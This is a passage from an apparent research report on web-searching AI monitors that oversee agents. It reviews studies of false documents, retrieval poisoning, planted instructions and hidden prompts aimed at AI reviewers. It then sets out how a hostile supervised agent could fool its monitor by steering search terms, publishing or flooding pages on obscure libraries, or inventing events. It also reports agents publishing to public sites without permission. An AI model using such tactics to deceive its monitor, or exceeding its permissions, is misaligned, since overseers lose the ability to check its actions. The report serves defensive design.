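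The publishers were invented, with names like the "MIT Quantum Simulation Center". The agents were giving credit to a name that sounded right. Ordinary software can address this weakness with a list of allowed domains, which would exclude an invented institute's page whatever name appeared on it.

Format had a larger effect in the open-source agents. Documents written like research papers misled 61.0% of reports, compared with 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Content may explain part of the difference, because a short post has room for fewer supporting details than a paper.

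In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 1,142 questions about common sense, moral judgment and general knowledge, and added a short passage to each. A relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of question. Irrelevant or empty passages usually lowered it by no more than 6 points, though the drop was 19 points for one combination of model and question type. The tone of the passage made little difference.

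The researchers rewrote the false passages in eight styles, including rumour, satire, propaganda and conspiracy theory. No style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third compared with a plain false statement. A monitor that looked for manipulative language would miss much of the danger, because a plainly worded, specific falsehood causes errors about as often.

The two findings on style are compatible. Becker and colleagues changed the rhetoric of a passage with no publisher listed, while Zhu and colleagues changed what kind of document a passage appeared to be. A model may give a claim the same weight whether or not it sounds like propaganda, and still give extra weight to text that looks like a journal article.

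### True pages that answer a different question

A perfect fact-check would stop all the false text described so far, but it would not stop a true page that the monitor applies to the wrong question. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent looking for the official winner of the Best Picture award. The agent finds an accurate page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and gives that film as its answer.

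The researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and rewrote each question so that it looked similar but had a different answer. They then added documents that correctly answered the rewritten question to the search results for the original. They tested three models, running each question three times with the extra documents and three times without.

Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi DeepResearch on a set of search questions called XBench. GPT-5 mini fell from 65.0% to 52.7% on the same questions. In every combination, the model gave the answer to the neighbouring question at a rate between 5% and 36%.

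These drops are much smaller than those in *Synthetic Web*, and the documents occasionally helped. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43.0% to 52.3% on one benchmark, and in at least one case it used the neighbouring fact as a clue to the right answer. It lost only 3.3 points on XBench, possibly because it rarely opened the added documents. In a sample of 100 runs, it opened at least one of them in 2 runs, while Tongyi did so in 74.

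Many of the documents stated the neighbouring question and its answer explicitly, which few real pages do. But the effect didn't depend on that format. In a separate test, Tongyi adopted the neighbouring answer 19% of the time from ordinary prose, compared with 23% from short records.

Vetting sources may not prevent this failure, because a vetted source contains many true statements about related questions. Suppose the maintainers of the old library once ran a different project, and their website correctly recommends the proposed package to replace that project. The page is on the right domain, its signature is valid and every sentence in it is true. A monitor that overlooks which library the page is about would still approve the wrong change.

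A web page can mislead a monitor even if nobody has attacked the website. A hostile agent could look for a true recommendation and then propose an action that closely resembles it. Vetting wouldn't catch the error, because it doesn't check whether the page fits the monitor's question.

Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep track of the question's exact conditions and to state what each piece of evidence supported before using it. The model then gave the neighbouring answer 14.3% of the time, down from 20.7%. Its accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so when it avoided the neighbouring answer, it often still got the question wrong.

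### Second opinions

Overseers could run several copies of a monitor and let them vote on or discuss the case. Becker and colleagues compared voting with discussion, using three copies of the same model. They showed a false passage to one, two or all three copies, and used only passages that two AI judges had confirmed were misleading.

When one copy had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than a simple vote among copies that didn't communicate. On the moral questions it was worse, by 7 to 12 points when the debate ended in a vote, because the misled copy persuaded some of the others. When two or three copies had read the passage, debate often did better than the simple vote, by up to 24 points. When all three had read it, debate was still 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single copy that had read nothing false.

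Monitors that share a search tool will often read the same pages, so they would resemble the group in which every copy is misled. Dividing the pages among the monitors isn't always enough. *ADMIT* reports that a vote over separately read passages often made its attacks more successful.

Other copies also adopted the misled copy's answer more often when it spoke last in a round (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). If overseers do use a debate, they could let a monitor that has not searched the web speak last.

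### How much the defences helped

Several simple defences reduced the damage, though none removed it.

| Defence | What the test counted | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to verify important claims (Zhu and colleagues) | DeerFlow reports adopting the false conclusion | 60–76% | 37–57% |
| A second agent that checks the finished report (Zhu and colleagues) | The same | 60–76% | 20–58% |
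| Both together (Zhu and colleagues) | The same | 60–76% | 15–62% |
| Removal of suspiciously similar texts (He and colleagues) | DEFAME verdicts reversed | 42.4% | 26.0% |
| The same (He and colleagues) | InFact verdicts reversed | 46.0% | 26.6% |

The ranges cover three models whose results differ widely. With Intern-S1-Pro, combining the first two defences left 62% of reports misled, more than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection as the agent that wrote the report, so the checking agent could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation.

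In Becker and colleagues' debates, it also helped to add one sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three copies had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting and 28 points under consensus, where the last speaker's answer decided the result. Under voting, it did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. The warning is therefore worth including in a monitor's instructions, although the models in *Synthetic Web* failed despite a similar one.

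Adding a separate agent to list unsupported claims before the vote never improved accuracy. By then the other agents had already stated their answers. In the *ADMIT* tests, a classifier trained to detect fake news labelled nearly all the false passages as real.

The most encouraging result is that models could apparently recognise misleading documents when that was their only task, though they often failed to do so during a longer one. While preparing their documents, Zhu and colleagues asked five models with web search to check each one separately, and all five classified every document in the final set as misleading. Three of those models also powered the research agents, which often adopted the same documents' conclusions.

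That suggests having the monitor check each decisive page as a separate task before it gives a verdict. But the result should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers kept only documents that all five models had rejected, so the set contained no falsehood that had fooled any of them. The models also searched the ordinary web, where nobody had planted supporting pages. And a strict check could reject a true announcement from last week if no other source has confirmed it yet.

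There is only weak evidence that more capable models are harder to deceive. In the deep research tests, the model with the middle score on a general intelligence index was misled least often with both agents. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which scored highest, adopted the false conclusion in 60% of reports with one agent and 65% with the other. None of these experiments included Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, whose strong results came from tests of planted instructions.

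### When the monitor declines to decide

A monitor that finds the evidence inadequate or contradictory can abstain instead of approving or blocking, and the software can hold the action until a person has looked at it.

The fact-checkers sometimes gave uncertain verdicts too. When He and colleagues planted false evidence at the 1% level, DEFAME gave a wrong verdict on 55.8% of claims and InFact on 65.3%. These figures include verdicts of "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence", which account for 13.4 and 19.3 points respectively, or about a quarter of DEFAME's failures and three-tenths of InFact's. The remaining failures were complete reversals of the correct verdict.

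Abstaining in this way is an error for a fact-checker, because the evidence did support an answer, but a monitor that abstains can prevent harm if the software then holds the action. If the software instead lets actions proceed unless the monitor objects, an abstention has the same effect as a wrong approval. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, didn't count "not enough information" as a successful attack in *ADMIT*, so their success rates leave out any abstentions that the planted passages caused.

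An attacker could also try to make the monitor abstain. Cui and Liu cite earlier research in which a single planted document reliably made a system refuse to answer particular questions. Such a document could delay a genuine update much as a false warning could, but the attacker would only need to create enough doubt, without convincing the monitor of any particular claim.

Models may also abstain needlessly. In one *Synthetic Web* run, o1 used its tools ten times and then answered that the data were incomplete, although several articles contained the information it needed. Suppose a monitor makes 1,000 lookups and an attacker has contaminated 10 of them. If the monitor abstains on all 10 and on 5% of the others, it sends about 60 cases to a person, about 50 of them false alarms. A reviewer could check 60 cases carefully, but probably not the 300 or more that a 30% rate would produce.

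In the library case, the monitor has good reason to abstain, because only a stranger's page calls the package official. The experiments suggest that a model may confidently accept that page's claim, so overseers shouldn't rely on the monitor to abstain on its own. Overseers could have the software record an abstention unless there is a statement from the maintainers that names both the old library and the new package.

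## How easily can someone put text in front of the monitor?

Anyone can publish a web page, but the page can mislead the monitor only if a search returns it. Getting it returned is hard for most strangers, easier for someone who knows what the monitor will search for, and easier still for the supervised agent, whose own claims supply most of the search terms.

### Getting a page into the results

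Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured this obstacle in systems that search a stored collection of documents. These systems use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system then returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's, five of them in these tests. A planted text d reaches the language model only if

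sim(q, d) > τ

where sim(q, d) is its similarity to the query q, and τ is the similarity of the fifth-best genuine document.

The researchers tested 100 queries on each of 11 public collections, which held between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, and planted one text per query. An ordinary planted instruction never reached the top five results because it was unrelated to the query. Copying the query into the text helped a little, though on one collection the text still reached the top five only about 20% of the time. The researchers then used software to find a short string of words that would make the text more similar to the query. With that string added, the text reached the top five for nearly every query on seven of the collections, and usually for more than 80% of queries on the harder ones. Finding the string cost as little as 21 cents per query.

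Large collections were no safer than small ones. The attack's success depended on how many genuine documents closely matched the query, since these raise τ. On a medical collection where τ averaged about 0.64, every attack succeeded. On the largest collection, τ was about 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed.

These results don't show how often a planted page would reach the first page of Google. Chang and colleagues tested only embedding-based retrieval, not systems that combine it with keyword search or re-rank the results. Web search engines also consider links and dates. The attacker must also know or guess the embedding model. Text tuned to one small Qwen model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's model, though text tuned to OpenAI's model reached the top five 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

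The attack can also fail after the planted text is retrieved. One such text was an instruction to answer "Yes" to whatever the user asked, which is close to making a monitor approve everything. It succeeded against most of the 11 open models tested, on nearly all the collections. But when GPT-4o worked as an agent searching an email archive, a similar text determined its answer in at most 16% of runs.

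### What ordinary searches return

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, looked at what Google returns when nobody is trying to attack the searcher. They took 1,000 fictional user profiles, had GPT-4.1 write a question each user might ask, and collected up to ten results per question. GPT-4.1 then flagged 380 of the 8,933 results (4.3%) as coming from content farms, which publish large amounts of shallow text to attract visitors from search engines.

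At most 38% of the searches could have included a flagged site, or about 32% if the sites were spread at random. A monitor that makes several lookups per decision would therefore retrieve such sites regularly. But no person checked GPT-4.1's judgments, and a content farm may be shallow but accurate. The questions were also ordinary users' questions. A monitor searching for information about an obscure software package might get better results, such as technical documentation, or much worse ones.

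In a second experiment, Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no questions about health, with and without Google results. Its answer changed in 46 cases. The researchers read these and found that the model had mostly become more willing to accept risky or unproven treatments, often after reading personal blogs. Some of the 46 changes may be chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Still, pages that were not written to deceive this model apparently made some of its answers more dangerous.

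The researchers describe one incident that is closer to a monitor's work. A developer used code that ChatGPT had taken from a fraudulent GitHub page in its search results. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500.

### Planted instructions on the public web

Planted instructions are much rarer than content farms. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched about half of a public web archive from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions. They reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the attack. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions among 1.2 billion addresses, on 9,676 pages belonging to 285 of 24.8 million sites.

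That is about one page in 124,000. If a monitor read ten random pages per lookup, about one lookup in 12,000 would include a planted instruction, which is below the strictest of the earlier break-even thresholds, one in 2,900. The true rate is higher, because the researchers could find only instructions that used familiar phrases. Search results also aren't random pages. Still, the risk of a monitor reading a planted instruction by accident looks small.

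Site operators had written 81% of the instructions, mostly to disrupt or turn away the programs that collect text for AI companies. At least 45% of the instructions were in the technical headers sent with a page, which a monitor reading only the page's text would never see. Instructions in visitors' comments made up only 1.8% of the total but appeared on 81 of the 285 sites, and vetting a site's owner does nothing to stop them. Planted instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites, though job boards, web hosts and shops had higher rates even among popular sites.

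Overseers can't count on anyone removing these instructions quickly. The Internet Archive had saved some of the affected pages a year earlier, and 66% of those pages already contained such an instruction then.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions worked by asking 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, and in 1.1% when they received the page's underlying code. Most of the instructions were hidden from human visitors, which is evident from the code but not from the plain text. A search tool that strips pages down to text to save space may therefore make a monitor slightly easier to mislead.

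Google ran a similar search on several monthly versions of the same archive, each covering two to three billion pages. It used Gemini to sort the matches and had people check the results. It found mostly pranks, experiments, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A small number were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but gives no absolute count, so the increase could be thousands of pages or a few dozen. The archive also leaves out most social media.

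Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, published its own examples of real attacks in the same week.

### Text aimed at AI systems that check things

Some people have already written text specifically for AI reviewers. In the best-documented cases, researchers who expected a journal or conference to use AI in peer review hid text in their manuscripts, often in white letters on a white background, to request a favourable report.

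Nikkei was the first to count papers with hidden prompts for AI reviewers, and found 17 from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Crouse (2025), in *Hidden AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Papers Only Positive Comments*. *Nature* independently found 18, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, as Smithsonian Magazine reports. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) also lists 18. The lists probably overlap, so the counts shouldn't be added together. At least ten of the prompts on the last list were simple requests for a positive review, while others included requests for acceptance or specific strengths to praise.

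Finding these notes doesn't show that any of them changed a decision, but notes that researchers wrote for controlled tests have changed AI reviews. The paper *ChatGPT* (2025) describes an experiment in which carefully written notes in 26 rejected papers reliably changed the tone of reviews by four commercial models. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites studies where hidden notes raised AI reviewers' ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses they reported. It also cites an experiment that used no hidden notes, where rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points.

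A case from advertising has a clearer criminal motive. In December 2025, the security firm Palo Alto Networks found a scam page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. *Fooling AI Agents*, by the company's research team, Unit 42, describes hidden text on the page meant to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it. The text included commands and a false claim that people had already checked the advert. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported case of its kind, and knows of no confirmed case of such text fooling an advertising checker in real use.

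Job applicants have tried something similar. Khodayari and colleagues found 23 sites with a total of 48 instructions for AI hiring software to favour a particular candidate.

In the peer review and advertising cases, the writers didn't need a search to retrieve their text, because a reviewer has to read the paper or advert it is reviewing. This is more like a supervised agent putting text in its own request than a stranger planting a page for a monitor to find. The cases still show that people will write for an AI checker when they want its approval, even if they know little about how it works.

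### Who might write for the monitor

How much protection the monitor gets from obscurity depends on who is writing.

Someone with no interest in this monitor may still write instructions for any AI system that visits their page. Most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found wouldn't help anyone get a harmful action approved. The most common one is a request for random numbers. If a monitor obeyed it, the output wouldn't be a verdict, and ordinary software could block the action. Such a page might delay an update, but it wouldn't let a malicious package through. Misleading content is more of a problem, since a careless article about a library can misinform a monitor even if its author never thought about monitors.

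An attacker who knows what the monitor will search for is more dangerous. Someone who publishes a false successor to a popular library can assume that a careful checker, human or AI, will look up the package's name. Their own page describing the package is probably the most relevant result for that name, so they don't need a trick to reach the top. The scam advertiser made much the same assumption about AI reviewers. Overseers could keep the monitor's queries secret, but an attacker could still guess that it will search for the package's name.

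The supervised agent has the best information. It knows which action it will propose, what it will claim and when the monitor will look. It can also write the request after seeing what a search returns. If it has internet access, it may be able to publish a page too. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had published to public sites without permission. No agent is publicly known to have written something for its own monitor to find, but the commercial monitors described earlier don't search the web themselves, so the agents they supervise would have had little reason to try.

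Overseers can make it harder for an agent to put text in front of the monitor by limiting where the agent can post. They could also have the monitor search a snapshot saved before the agent began its task. That would exclude anything the agent published during the task, but not a page that an accomplice published before the snapshot. The snapshot would have to come from a search index or archive, because an agent can put a false date on its own page.

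### Who supplies the search terms

An agent that can't publish anything still influences what the monitor reads if the monitor builds its search query from the agent's claims. For example, the monitor could check the library replacement by searching for the new package's name and the word "successor". That query favours pages that call the package a successor, and the people most likely to write such pages are its publisher and anyone the publisher has persuaded. A search for the old library's name and "maintainers' announcement" would favour different pages, including some that don't mention the new package.

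The monitor first checks the agent's claim with a query based on terms the agent chose. It may then find three pages that support the claim and treat them as independent confirmation, even though the claim led it to those pages.

Having the monitor reword the agent's claim before searching is probably not enough to keep planted text out of the results. When Chang and colleagues reworded the queries their attacks were built for, the planted text's chance of reaching the top five results fell by less than 10% on most collections. They could restore that chance by preparing the text for several wordings at once. In their email tests, agents often rewrote the user's question before searching, sometimes beyond recognition, but the specially prepared email still reached the top five at least 98% of the time.

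It would be safer for overseers to have ordinary software write the monitor's first query, using only names that were in the project's files before the agent started work. In the library case, these names include the old library but not the alleged successor. If pages about the old library never mention the successor, the monitor has evidence from a search that the agent didn't influence. It can then search for the successor separately, taking into account that the publisher may have written most of the results.

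This doesn't remove the agent's influence, because the agent still decides which library to replace. A hostile agent could look through the project's several hundred libraries for one whose search results already suit it.

### Events with few pages about them

The agent would do best to choose a library that hardly anyone writes about. Suppose a search returns ten pages. If 40 genuine pages discuss a well-known library's withdrawal, a false page has to rank above the tenth-best of them to appear. If only two genuine pages discuss an obscure library's withdrawal, up to eight places are open to any page roughly on the subject. An attacker could fill all eight with their own pages for the price of a few web addresses.

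This agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that attacks were easiest where few genuine documents closely matched the query. They studied fixed collections rather than breaking news, so applying their finding to last week's events is an inference. But a recent event probably has few pages about it, because people have had little time to write them.

Flooding also defeats a divided monitor's vote, since eight false pages would outnumber two genuine ones. The margin rule wouldn't help if the overseers had allowed for only two hostile pages. A list of allowed domains would exclude the false pages on unlisted sites.

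Invented events are the hardest claims for a monitor to check. Suppose the agent claims that the maintainers of an obscure library withdrew it yesterday, when they are still working on it. Almost nobody publishes a page to say that a library has not been withdrawn, so a monitor that searches for the withdrawal may find only the attacker's page. To discover the lie, it would have to look for something that should exist if the claim were false, such as a new version of the library released this morning.
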